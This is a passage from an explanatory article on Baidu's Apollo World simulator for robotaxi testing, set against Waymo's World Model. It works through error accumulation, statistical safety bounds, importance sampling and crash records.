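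Baidu models the robotaxi and the surrounding traffic jointly. Suppose two simulated drivers meet where parked cars leave room for only one, and each is as likely to go as to wait. If the simulator chose each driver's action separately, both would go in a quarter of the runs and collide, and both would wait in another quarter. Real drivers watch each other, so one usually goes and the other waits. A joint model assigns a probability to each combination of actions, so it can make "both go" as rare as it is on the street. The AI Driver chooses the robotaxi's action, and the model only predicts how everyone else responds.

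It is unclear how these agents work with the generative model. They may first set the position of each car and pedestrian, from which the generator then draws the scene. Alternatively, a single model may generate everything, so that a "driver" is only a pattern in its predictions. *Point as Skeleton* (2026), a paper on closed-loop driving simulation, says that recent autoregressive models give less direct control over individual road users than simulators that update each object's position and the map at every step.

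The difference affects what an engineer can adjust. According to Synced, Apollo World lets engineers make traffic denser and make other drivers more aggressive or more cautious and law-abiding. With explicit agents, "more aggressive" could simply mean a shorter following distance. A single model that generates everything has to learn what the setting means, and someone has to check that aggressive drivers follow more closely without, for example, also running more red lights.

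The setting can change which software looks better. In the braking example, suppose the car behind follows at 8 metres instead of 15. Its driver still takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The table compares two versions of the AI Driver, one of which brakes more gently.

| Robotaxi's braking | Distance left to the pedestrian's path | Final gap if the car behind started at 15 m | Final gap if it started at 8 m |
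|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | 5.0 m | Collision at 4 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 3.3 m | 9.2 m | 2.2 m |

In aggressive traffic, only the harder braking leads to a rear-end collision. Software trained in such traffic would learn to brake gently, which leaves the pedestrian less than half the margin that harder braking does. If drivers in the real city keep 15 metres apart, the training has made the car more dangerous to pedestrians for little benefit. Baidu would need to match the setting to each city but has not explained how it does so.

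Apollo Go's cars have recorded how people respond to earlier versions of the driving software. If a new version merges into smaller gaps, there may be few recordings of how other drivers react to that. The simulator then has to extrapolate their reactions to the new behavior, which is what the engineers most want to test.

### Weather and scenery

Synced reports that engineers can also set the same stretch of road in a rainforest, a desert, a tunnel or a snowy forest, on a coast, or under the northern lights. The road layout stays roughly the same while the light, weather and sensor data change. Baidu's 2019 AADS system could not change the weather in this way.

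Keeping the road constant makes it easier to identify why the AI Driver fails. If it handles a junction by day but misses a pedestrian there at dusk, the change in light is the likely cause. In a road test, the traffic would have changed too.

A simulator has to model how snow affects grip as well as how it looks. On packed snow, a car may slow by only about 2 metres per second squared. The robotaxi in the example would then need 25 metres to stop and would cross the pedestrian's path at about 4.5 metres per second. If the simulator painted the street white but kept the grip of a dry road, the robotaxi would stop with 7.5 metres to spare. Synced's example of longer braking distances in rain shows that Baidu is aware of the issue, but Baidu has published no braking distances from Apollo World to compare with real ones.

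Falling snow creates a similar difficulty in the lidar data, because it can reflect laser pulses and produce points where there is no solid object. Leaving these points out of the simulation would make the AI Driver's task easier than on a real winter road, but adding too many might teach it to ignore small objects.

### From order to drop-off

A test in Apollo World can cover a whole taxi ride. The car accepts an order anywhere in the virtual city, drives to the passenger, and takes them to any destination. Yang told the Shenzhen audience that Apollo World "focuses more on closed-loop simulation of complete tasks", according to Lucia. Synced counts this and Apollo World's road users, which make their own decisions, as advantages over Waymo's simulator.

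Complete trips can reveal mistakes that don't show up in short scenes. Suppose the AI Driver stays in the right-hand lane to avoid a slow lorry, and 40 seconds later has to cross two lanes of dense traffic to turn left. It would pass a ten-second test of avoiding the lorry, and a ten-second test of the turn would start with the car already in the correct lane. Picking up a passenger is another example, since the car may have to stop beside a row of parked cars and then rejoin traffic.

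Long trips also require memory. If the robotaxi passes a van parked in the road and returns to the same street five minutes later, the van should still be there or have driven off for some plausible reason. Baidu calls this persistence.

Synced also describes a virtual fleet, in which many simulated cars carry out different orders at the same time, but doesn't specify whether they share one city. If each car drives in its own copy, the fleet only makes testing faster, whereas a shared city would also let engineers test how robotaxis affect each other, for example when six arrive to pick up passengers from the same concert.

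### How errors accumulate

The length of a trip makes it much harder to simulate correctly. The following calculation is illustrative and does not use measurements of Apollo World. At 10 steps a second, a 20-minute trip has 12,000 steps. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error serious enough to spoil the test, such as a cyclist who vanishes. If these errors are independent, the share of trips without any is

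(1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

About 70 per cent of the trips would contain at least one serious error. At 30 steps a second, with the same chance of error per step, that share would rise to 97 per cent.

For comparison, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* shows videos of 45 seconds, or 450 steps at the same rate.

| Chance of an error per step | 45-second clips without errors | 20-minute trips without errors |
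|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.6% | 30.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.96% | 98.8% |

The difference between the first two rows would be hard to notice in 45-second clips, but over a full trip it determines whether most of the results are usable. Good short clips are therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate a taxi ride.

Errors in a real model would cluster rather than occur independently, because the model continues from its own frames and one odd frame makes the next more likely to be odd. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more trips have no errors but the rest have more. Some errors also disappear by themselves, as when a misshapen car turns off the road, and many don't affect driving at all, such as a change in the lettering on a shop sign.

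Small errors in a constant direction do more damage than random ones. If the simulated street slips one millimetre to the left at every step, it is 12 metres out of place after 12,000 steps. If each step moves it one millimetre to the left or right at random, the typical displacement is √12,000 millimetres, or about 11 centimetres. The average size of the error at a single step is the same in both cases, so checking it would not distinguish them.

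A fixed map could correct the position of the street at regular intervals, but it would not help with the vanishing cyclist. Wei mentions maps among the assets that Baidu connects with its simulator, but does not say whether the model uses them for this correction.

Errors in the simulated world can produce false failures or false passes. A car that appears from nowhere may cause a collision that was not the AI Driver's fault, and engineers waste time investigating it. If a cyclist vanishes just before an impact, the test records a pass instead of a failure, and engineers have no reason to review the trip.

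### One billion frames

Baidu trained Apollo World on more than a billion "high-value" frames, Lucia reports, but the company has not explained what counts as a frame. A billion frames would be about 28,000 hours of driving if a frame is one moment, recorded ten times a second, or about 2,800 hours if the car has ten cameras and each camera's image counts separately. Either would be large by research standards. The public driving benchmark nuPlan has 1,500 hours, according to Zidan and colleagues, and BEVWorld's largest dataset had three million frames.

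Most hours on the road are alike, so it makes sense to select frames for training, but selection changes how often each kind of event appears. If near misses make up one recorded hour in a thousand but one training hour in ten, the model may produce them far more often than they happen on real roads unless Baidu corrects for it. This can be useful for practice because it gives the AI Driver more difficult situations, but it would distort an estimate of how often the car gets into dangerous situations.

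Sia describes how the model and the fleet are supposed to improve each other. When Apollo Go's cars meet a difficult situation, Baidu turns it into a test that it can repeat and vary. Baidu uses the results to develop the next version of the AI Driver, which then meets new situations on the road. Apollo World can also generate scenes that no car has recorded. Engineers could turn one recorded near miss with a cyclist into 120 tests by combining five speeds, four traffic densities and six kinds of weather, though all the tests would be variations of the same event.

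The simulator and the driving software both learn from Apollo Go's recordings, so they can share a blind spot that more data from the same cars may not fix. For example, if the fleet has never encountered a horse-drawn cart, the AI Driver may not recognise one, and Apollo World is unlikely to put one on the road unless an engineer asks for it.

Baidu has also given little detail on how the AI Driver trains in the simulator. Synced writes that the car adjusts its next moves based on feedback from the environment, which resembles reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The Chinese car maker XPENG (2026) names reinforcement learning as a use of its own world model, X-World. If Baidu does the same, the car's driving would depend heavily on how Baidu balances Wang's conflicting goals when it sets the rewards and penalties. A large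 penalty for collisions and a small one for delay would make the car too cautious, and the opposite would make it too aggressive.

### What Baidu has not disclosed

As of early December 2026, Baidu does not appear to have published a technical report on Apollo World. Yang's summary of Baidu's third-quarter results, from two weeks after the launch, doesn't mention the model. The public information comes from the Shenzhen presentation and articles about it, several of which read like advertising.

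Competitors have been more open. XPENG released a technical report in April 2026 that covers X-World's data, architecture, training and validation. Xiaomi's report includes FID and FVD scores on nuScenes, so readers can compare its model's images and videos with those of other models. Zidan and colleagues describe common closed-loop tests for driving software. In the CARLA simulator, researchers count how many routes a car completes and how many traffic offences it commits, while nuPlan scores how the software drives among traffic that reacts to it. Baidu has published no comparable scores for the AI Driver in Apollo World.

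| Not disclosed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model size and computing hardware | Determine the cost of a simulated trip |
| How Baidu selected the training frames | Affects which cities, weather and events the model knows well |
| Accuracy of the images and lidar points | Affects whether the AI Driver makes the same perception mistakes as on the road |
| Reaction times and following distances of traffic agents, compared with real drivers | Decide whether a near miss in simulation would be one in the city |
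| Share of complete trips with a serious simulation error | Decides how many test results are usable |

Baidu could address the third and fourth rows without revealing how the model works. For one city, it could publish the distribution of following distances in its recordings next to the distribution in Apollo World. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but simulated drivers could still react incorrectly to a new manoeuvre even if the distributions matched.

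### The planned extension to robots

Baidu says it could extend the technology behind Apollo World to robots. According to Eastmoney, Wang argued that driving is the harder problem, because robots that dance or fold clothes mostly carry out planned movements in a limited space, whereas a car of nearly two tonnes has to deal with unpredictable people on an open road. The same article reports an opposing view from the industry that household robots are harder because they work in three dimensions, while a self-driving car is closer to a box avoiding obstacles in two.

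Both comparisons are fair, and they concern different difficulties. Some of Apollo World should carry over to robots, including generating scenes step by step and matching several sensors. But the AI Driver controls only steering, throttle and brakes, while a humanoid robot may have dozens of joints. Contact is the larger obstacle. A driving simulator can end a test at a collision, because the collision is a failure. A robot folding a shirt has to touch it, so its simulator must predict how the cloth bends and slips at each moment, and a billion frames of traffic contain very little about that.

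Xiaomi's second model already covers both driving and robotics. Its developers tested it on tasks from both fields, checking whether views from several cameras agreed and whether the scene changed correctly in response to actions. The launch reports for Apollo World mention robots only as a possibility, without a date or a first product.

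## What 100,000 simulated kilometres a day can show

Baidu says Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. According to Reuters, the company equates this with about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver. The source of the comparison is unclear, because Synced credits it to unnamed industry insiders and Wei to an industry estimate that Baidu cited.

To cover 100,000 km in three years, the test car in the comparison drives about 91 km a day, which takes less than four hours at an average city speed of 25 km/h. In a similar calculation, the Chinese AI news site QbitAI assumes 150 km a day in *百度无人车搞出“黑客帝国”* (2026). At that rate, the car would need 22 months.

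Apollo Go's fleet drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, or some 370,000 a day, nearly four times Apollo World's maximum. Baidu therefore needs a simulator to test software that may not be safe enough for passengers and to repeat dangerous situations as often as it likes, rather than to collect more kilometres.

At 25 km/h, driving 100,000 km takes 4,000 hours, so covering that distance in a day requires about 170 simulated cars driving day and night in real time. QbitAI reports that Baidu made the model fast enough with knowledge distillation, a technique in which a faster model learns to imitate a slower one. The faster model might copy ordinary traffic well but unusual behaviour badly, and Baidu has published no comparison of the two models.

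Those 4,000 hours would be 12,000 trips of 20 minutes each. At the earlier example's error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, only about 3,600 of them would be free of serious simulation errors. Baidu's figure is a maximum, and the usable distance may be much smaller.

### A week of simulation per version

Baidu also reports 700,000 km of road testing for each software version. Apollo World could simulate that distance in a week. One test car driving 91 km a day would need 21 years, and a hundred cars would need 11 weeks.

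The time saved is greatest for bad software. Suppose a new version gets into a dangerous situation every 50,000 km on average. A hundred test cars would take five or six days to encounter the first one, and a safety driver would have to prevent the crash. The simulator would encounter it in half a day without putting anyone at risk.

QbitAI writes that computing power can take over part of the testing. But Chinaz's short news summary, *百度首次发布物理AI世界模型Apollo World* (2026), reports that Baidu acknowledged that a world model cannot yet fully reproduce the real environment, and that engineers still have to combine its data with data from the road.

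New cities add to the validation work, and Gasgoo reports that enlarged service areas also need another round. If every round took 700,000 km, 28 cities would require 19.6 million km for a single version, or more than six months of simulation at full capacity. Baidu would have to add computers or accept shorter tests in some cities.

Reuters describes Apollo World as part of a race among carmakers to develop self-driving vehicles more cheaply. Simulated driving is not necessarily cheaper than road testing, and whether Apollo World saves money depends on prices that Baidu has not published. Safety drivers averaging 25 km/h would take 28,000 hours to cover 700,000 km. At an assumed 8 dollars an hour, their wages would total 224,000 dollars. If each simulated car needed eight rented AI chips at 2 dollars an hour per chip, the same 28,000 hours would cost 448,000 dollars. However, road testing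 also needs cars, and a serious crash would cost far more than the wages.

Frank McCleary, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, told Reuters that robotaxi companies "still have the capex [capital expenditure] of training models", in addition to the cost of vehicles. A simulator adds another model to train. McCleary also said that the speed of a launch depends on how well the technology adapts to a new environment. A simulator could pay for itself if it allowed Baidu to launch in a city months earlier.

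### What a clean run proves

How safe a version must be to pass Baidu's road test, 700,000 km without a dangerous situation, is a matter of probability.

Suppose dangerous situations occur independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per million kilometres. The chance of driving n million kilometres without one is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

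e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if software drives n million kilometres without a dangerous situation, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/n dangerous situations per million kilometres. For 700,000 km, n is 0.7 and the bound is about 4.3 per million kilometres, or one every 234,000 km. The true rate may be far lower, but a higher one is implausible because software with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty.

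| True rate per million km | Chance of a clean 700,000 km |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4.3 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The test is good at stopping very bad software, but poor at distinguishing the versions in the first two rows, even though one is ten times as safe as the other. That difference matters for a large fleet, because if all of Apollo Go's cars ran software with a rate of 4.3, they would get into one or two dangerous situations every day.

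A single dangerous situation in 700,000 km would raise the upper bound from 4.3 to 6.8 per million km, and the cars would have to drive about 1.1 million km in total to bring it back to 4.3. The bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as dangerous, which Baidu has not defined publicly. A cautious safety driver who takes over early may prevent a situation that the software would have handled badly, and the run would still show no dangerous situations.

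The rule also assumes a constant rate. If the test cars drive mostly in dry weather, their clean record is weak evidence of how they would perform in snow, and 700,000 km in Shenzhen cannot establish how the software handles drivers in Dubai.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If Baidu tested twenty versions that each had a true rate of 4.3 dangerous situations per million kilometres, one would pass by luck on average. A version with a rate of one per million that had to start again after every dangerous situation would need to drive about a million kilometres on average to complete 700,000 without one. Baidu's average is more than 700,000 km per version, which suggests that either most versions pass quickly or Baidu does not count the failed attempts.

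The same formula works for simulated driving, but the bound then applies to the simulated city, and to the real one only as far as the two match. Baidu would also need to reserve some streets and some kinds of simulated driver for tests, so that the AI Driver cannot pass by having learned them in training.

### Injuries and deaths

A dangerous situation is a warning sign, but passengers and regulators care more about how often people get hurt. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by that measure.

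"Driving to Safety" starts from the death rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. The table converts the paper's distances to kilometres and adds the time Apollo World would need to simulate them at its maximum output.

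| Event | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Clean distance needed | Time at 100,000 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 2.5 million km | 25 days |
| Reported injury | 77 | 6.3 million km | 9 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 | 443 million km | 12 years |

Kalra and Paddock used a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour as an example of a method that is far too slow. Such a fleet would cover about 97,000 km a day, which is close to Apollo World's maximum.

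Twelve years is also the best case, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 700 million km, or 19 years of simulation. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, which Apollo World would need almost 400 years to simulate.

Baidu's 700,000 km is less than even the distance in the first row. A version known only to have driven this far without a crash could still crash more than three times as often as American drivers do. Baidu's criterion is stricter because it covers dangerous situations, most of which don't end in a crash. If one in ten did, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 0.43 per million km, below the human rate of about 1.2. But this calculation depends on a reliable figure for the share of dangerous situations that end in crashes, which may change with each version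 of the software.

### Making rare events common

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic spends nearly all of its time on uneventful driving. Engineers can instead use importance sampling, which means making dangerous events much more frequent than on the road and correcting for this afterwards.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the AI Driver fails to stop in time in 2 per cent of those cases. The true rate of such collisions is then one in 5 million trips. Engineers who don't know this rate simulate 10,000 trips and make the child run out on half of them.

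Each collision then gets a weight, which is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

w = p / q = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

| 10,000 simulated trips | Ordinary traffic | Child runs out on half the trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of times the child runs out | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Expected collisions | 0.002 | 100 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Weighted collisions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

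Dividing 0.002 by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of one collision in 5 million trips. The two columns agree on average, but 10,000 trips in ordinary traffic would almost certainly produce no collisions, and so no useful estimate. An estimate based on 100 collisions is accurate to within roughly 10 per cent. Apollo World could produce that many in less than a day, but in ordinary traffic it would need 500 million trips, which would take 114 years.

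The correction is only as accurate as p. If children run out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Engineers can estimate p from Apollo Go's recordings if the event is common enough. In 23 million rides, an event that happens on one trip in 100,000 should have occurred about 230 times, but a child running out at dusk on a wet road may never have occurred. Engineers can multiply the separate probabilities of the child, the dusk and the rain, but this assumes that the three are unrelated, which may not be true around a school in winter.

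The method also does little to make the estimate more precise for dangers that nobody thought to make more common. In the example, the trips without a child have a weight of about 2, because the simulator runs half as many of them as it would in ordinary traffic. If the AI Driver hits a cyclist on one of these trips, that one collision adds 2 / 10,000 to the estimate, a thousand times as much as all the collisions with the child together. The estimate is therefore very erratic for other dangers, even though it is precise for the one the engineers had in mind.

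Choosing what to exaggerate is fairly easy with one child and one van. In dense traffic, danger tends to build up from several drivers' choices over many steps, and the weights of those choices multiply. If the simulator doubles the probability of a driver's action at 20 steps in a row, the run's weight falls to about one in a million. Weights can then differ so much between runs that a few runs dominate the average.

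Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their simulated drivers usually follow patterns from real traffic data. A neural network learns when one of them should do something hostile, such as cutting in. Because it intervenes only at those moments, the weights stay manageable.

Almost every moment of driving is harmless, with nothing to learn from, which makes such a network hard to train just as it makes testing slow. The researchers therefore deleted the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method dense. They then tested a real self-driving car in simulated traffic on a highway test track and an urban one. With this method, they measured the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than they could have in normal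 traffic.

If even the lower figure applied to Apollo World, the 12 years in the RAND calculation would fall to four or five days. It may not apply, because the gain depends on how rare crashes are and what causes them, and a hostile driver exposes only some weaknesses. For example, an AI Driver could deal well with every car that cuts in but overlook pedestrians when a low sun shines on a wet road. To find such weaknesses, engineers would have to search through light and weather as well as behaviour, and every situation would need realistic camera images and lidar points.

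Baidu's engineers can vary recorded events, and can also restart a failed test from the same initial conditions and change how the surrounding cars behave, according to QbitAI. None of the launch reports mentions weighting simulated events by how often they happen on real roads. Without such weights, Baidu can find faults and check whether it has fixed them, but it cannot convert the number of failures into a crash rate.

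Unweighted tests can even rank the worse version higher. In this invented example, half of the test scenes involve a child running out and half a car cutting in, but on the road cars cut in 100 times as often as children run out.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when a child runs out | 6% | 2% |
| Fails when a car cuts in | 2% | 2.4% |
| Failures in 1,000 test scenes | 40 | 22 |
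| Failures on the road, per 100 children and 10,000 cars | 206 | 242 |

The new version fails 45 per cent less often in the test and 17 per cent more often on the road. It may still be the better choice, since hitting a child is worse than scraping a car, but the engineers should know about the higher failure rate on the road before they decide.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a 45.5 per cent lower collision rate in an industrial closed-loop simulation in *World Engine*, a project that gives driving software further training after its main training. Whether the reduction would be similar on real roads depends on how closely the mix of simulated scenes resembles real traffic. The team also tested the software over about 200 km of real roads with no disengagements, meaning that nobody had to take over from it. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one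 disengagement every 67 km. The road test shows that the software can drive a real car, but the evidence for fewer collisions still comes from the simulation.

### The road record of the end-to-end system

Baidu's end-to-end software has a longer record. According to Chinaz, Wang Liang said in Shenzhen that about 100 Apollo Go robotaxis were using it and had driven close to a million kilometres fully driverless. Seyfferth's *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (2026), published in the German web magazine Dr. Web, also gives the number of cars as 100. A JRJ article puts the distance at over a million kilometres, but it carries a notice that the text was generated by AI.

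Given the number of cars, the total of "over a million" kilometres is unlikely to be much more than a million. At QbitAI's figure of 150 km a day each, 100 cars would need 67 days to drive a million kilometres and almost two years to drive ten million.

Chinaz calls the distance "safe" without defining the word. If it means that there were no crashes of any kind, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 crashes per million kilometres. The American drivers in the RAND calculation had about 1.2 reported crashes per million kilometres, so even a record with no crashes does not yet show that the system is as safe as they are. To show that, the 100 cars would need to drive another 1.5 million kilometres without a crash, which would take about 100 days. Showing the same for deaths would take them 81 years. The whole Apollo Go fleet could do it in a little over three years if Baidu installed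 the software in every car and then left it unchanged.

QbitAI reports that the end-to-end system runs on part of the fleet in China and is gradually replacing Baidu's older approach, so other software drove most of the fleet's 240 million driverless kilometres. Those kilometres are useful evidence about what the two systems share, such as the brakes and sensors, and about how often people step into the road, but they are much weaker evidence about how the new software reacts. Chinaz reports that the new software learns from recorded driving, and that Baidu has to filter out the bad habits of human drivers. If the filter misses one, such as following too closely, the new system could have a fault that the old one never had.

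A million kilometres without a serious crash would not rule out that the new software is more dangerous than the old. Suppose the old software had one serious crash every 10 million km. If the new software is just as safe, it has a 90 per cent chance of driving its first million kilometres without one. If it is five times as dangerous, the chance is still 61 per cent, and if it is ten times as dangerous, 37 per cent.

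## Waymo's world model

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, also tests its driving software in a generated world. It publishes crash figures for its fleet, so it has given more evidence of how its cars perform on the road than Baidu has for its end-to-end software.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) announced Waymo's simulator in February, nine months before Baidu presented Apollo World. The simulator generates camera images and lidar points for Waymo's driving software, the Waymo Driver. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that generates lifelike 3D environments that users can act in.

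Genie 3 dates from 2025 and already has a successor, Genie 4. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported on 28 October that Google had opened Genie 4 to selected testers. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the new model relies on Google's Gemini models to help keep a simulation coherent. That coherence would be useful for simulating long drives. Waymo's announcement describes only the version of its world model built on Genie 3.

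### From ordinary video to lidar

Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from recordings made by their developers' own cars. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can show situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. This reduces the risk of a blind spot shared by the simulator and the driving software, such as horse-drawn carts.

But ordinary video contains no lidar data. Waymo says it used "specialized post-training" (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose) to transfer what Genie 3 learned from flat video to the kind of lidar data its cars record. It has not described the training data or the method. The obvious source is its own fleet, whose cars record images and lidar points at the same moment. A model could learn from these pairs that the back of a lorry returns an even patch of points and that a hedge returns a ragged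 one. It would then have to apply this to animals that no Waymo car has scanned.

The model could, for example, get distance wrong. In a camera image, a 3-metre-tall elephant 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.5-metre calf 10 metres away, but the lidar points have to place the animal at one distance or the other. The robotaxi in the earlier braking example needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it would stop in time for the adult but hit the calf.

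The following images must match that choice. After the car moves forward 5 metres, an animal that started 20 metres away should look a third taller, and one that started at 10 metres should look twice as tall.

Waymo's announcement shows the lidar points around a simulated elephant but gives no figures for their accuracy. Waymo could measure accuracy in ordinary traffic by generating lidar points from recorded camera images and comparing them with the real ones, as Baidu's researchers did with BEVWorld.

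Waymo can also convert video from a phone or dashcam into a simulation. Its examples come from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Waymo says this method gives the most realistic results because the scenes come from real footage. That is true of what the camera filmed, but a dashcam records no lidar and usually faces forward, while a robotaxi has sensors on all sides. The model therefore has to generate the lidar points and probably most of what is beside and behind the car.

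### Controlling a scene

Engineers can change what the simulated car does, how the scene is laid out, or what a written instruction asks for.

Engineers can replay a real drive with the car acting differently. In Waymo's example, the Waymo Driver gave way, and the engineers want to know whether it could safely have been more confident. Suppose it was waiting to turn left across the path of a car 50 metres away, approaching at 12.5 metres per second. The turn takes 3.5 seconds and the other car arrives after 4, which leaves a margin of half a second. If the other driver notices the turn after one second and slows down at 1 metre per second squared, the margin doubles to about a second. As in the lane-change example, the result depends on how the simulated driver reacts, and Waymo's announcement includes no comparison with real drivers' reactions.

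The new route also requires images from places the cameras never went. Waymo compares its model with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a recorded scene out of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Its images break down when the simulated car moves too far from the recorded route. Waymo's model fills the gaps with plausible scenery, which looks better but can hide mistakes. If a parked van blocked the cameras' view of a child on the pavement, a reconstruction may have an obvious hole there, while Waymo's model may show an empty pavement.

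Layout control lets engineers change the road, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users. For example, they could close one lane of an ordinary freeway with cones and have a lorry merge late in front of the robotaxi.

Written instructions are the most flexible control. Waymo's demonstration combines six times of day with five kinds of weather. Engineers can also create a whole scene from text. Waymo's rare scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an encounter with an elephant.

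In the elephant scene, the driving software has to recognise an unfamiliar obstacle and leave it enough room. In the flood, it has to decide whether the water is too deep, even though the water hides the road. A real tornado would also push the car sideways, and Waymo has not explained whether its model simulates that force. A model can learn from video how a tornado looks, but video contains much less information about how a car handles in one.

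### Waymo and Baidu compared

Both simulators generate camera and lidar data and respond to the car's actions. The main differences in what the companies have made public are these:

| | Waymo World Model | Apollo World |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Genie 3, trained on general video and then adapted to driving | Over a billion selected frames; no general model named |
| Other road users | Engineers can place them and set their behaviour; Waymo says traffic reacts to the car | Traffic agents with their own goals; engineers can set how dense and aggressive traffic is |
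| Longest test shown | Extended scenes, such as a drive through a busy neighbourhood | A whole taxi ride, from order to drop-off |
| Accuracy of the simulator | No figures in the announcement | No figures published |
| Crashes on the road | Comparison with human drivers, covering five metropolitan areas | No crash count in the latest quarterly summary |

Chinese coverage of Apollo World presents the second and third rows as advantages for Baidu. Synced writes that, judging by Waymo's public material, interactions in Waymo's scenes still depend more on engineers' settings, and that Waymo has not shown a complete order. Wei more bluntly contrasts Waymo's elephants with Baidu's completed taxi ride.

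Waymo's February announcement focuses on scenes that engineers compose, but the company also shows the Waymo Driver evading a car going the wrong way. That simulation begins with a real event, then switches to images and lidar points that the model generates in real time, so the software is driving in a scene that no longer follows the recording.

In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejected replay, as Baidu does, because other drivers react to what the autonomous car does. In its example, a vehicle cuts across three lanes of a freeway, the Waymo Driver swerves or brakes, and the surrounding traffic reacts. The passage links to the World Model announcement. Waymo doesn't explain whether the world model produces these reactions or other software controls each simulated driver. The same question is open for Apollo World.

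Letting engineers set the traffic's behaviour is also useful, because an engineer who has corrected a fault needs the same lorry to merge at the same moment to check the correction. Simulated drivers that make their own decisions are better for finding unexpected faults. Baidu's simulator has traffic settings too, so the difference between it and Waymo's may be small.

Synced is right that Waymo's announcement contains no complete taxi ride. The longest examples include passing a stopped vehicle on a freeway with fast traffic and driving up a steep street among motorcyclists. Waymo plays them at four times normal speed and doesn't give their length. It acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable, and uses a more efficient version of the model for them. Baidu has shown a complete ride, but one success doesn't establish how often errors such as a vanishing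 cyclist would spoil others.

Waymo reports far more simulated driving than Baidu. In an August article, it cited tens of billions of simulated miles, without specifying the period. At its maximum of 100,000 kilometres a day, Apollo World would need about 440 years to simulate 10 billion miles. But Waymo doesn't say how many of its miles use the World Model. A simulator that only moves objects around on a map needs much less computing power than one that generates every camera image, so the two companies' totals may describe very different tests.

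Waymo is also more cautious than Baidu about end-to-end driving, because it is hard to understand how such systems make decisions. Its cars therefore have a separate safety system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Another AI model, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. According to Waymo, the driving software might otherwise end up evaluating its own performance.

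### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas in its safety analysis. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The numbers of crashes in this table follow approximately from the reductions that Waymo publishes:

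| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 78 | 435 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The figure for all injuries is based on enough crashes to be fairly precise, but the one for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on about three. If crashes occur independently, a count of three is plausible for any true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85 to 99 per cent. The distance is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation for deaths, but Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries.

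An analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports the Institute's finding that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's own analysis, though the two may not count the same kinds of crash.

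This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but it reveals little about how much the World Model contributed. When Waymo announced the model in February, the fleet had already driven nearly 200 million miles, roughly 70 per cent of the June total. Waymo may have used the model internally before then, but the cars also benefited from detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, the onboard safety system and older simulators. To measure the model's contribution, Waymo would have to compare software developed with the model to software developed without it.

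The record also leaves out many of the conditions that the World Model can simulate. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89 per cent of the distance, and snow is rare in all five areas, so a low crash rate there cannot confirm that the simulated snow on the Golden Gate Bridge behaves like real snow. Freeways are another gap, since Waymo specified in an earlier edition of the analysis, with data through December 2025, that its human benchmarks covered only surface streets.

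### Closed freeways and flooded streets

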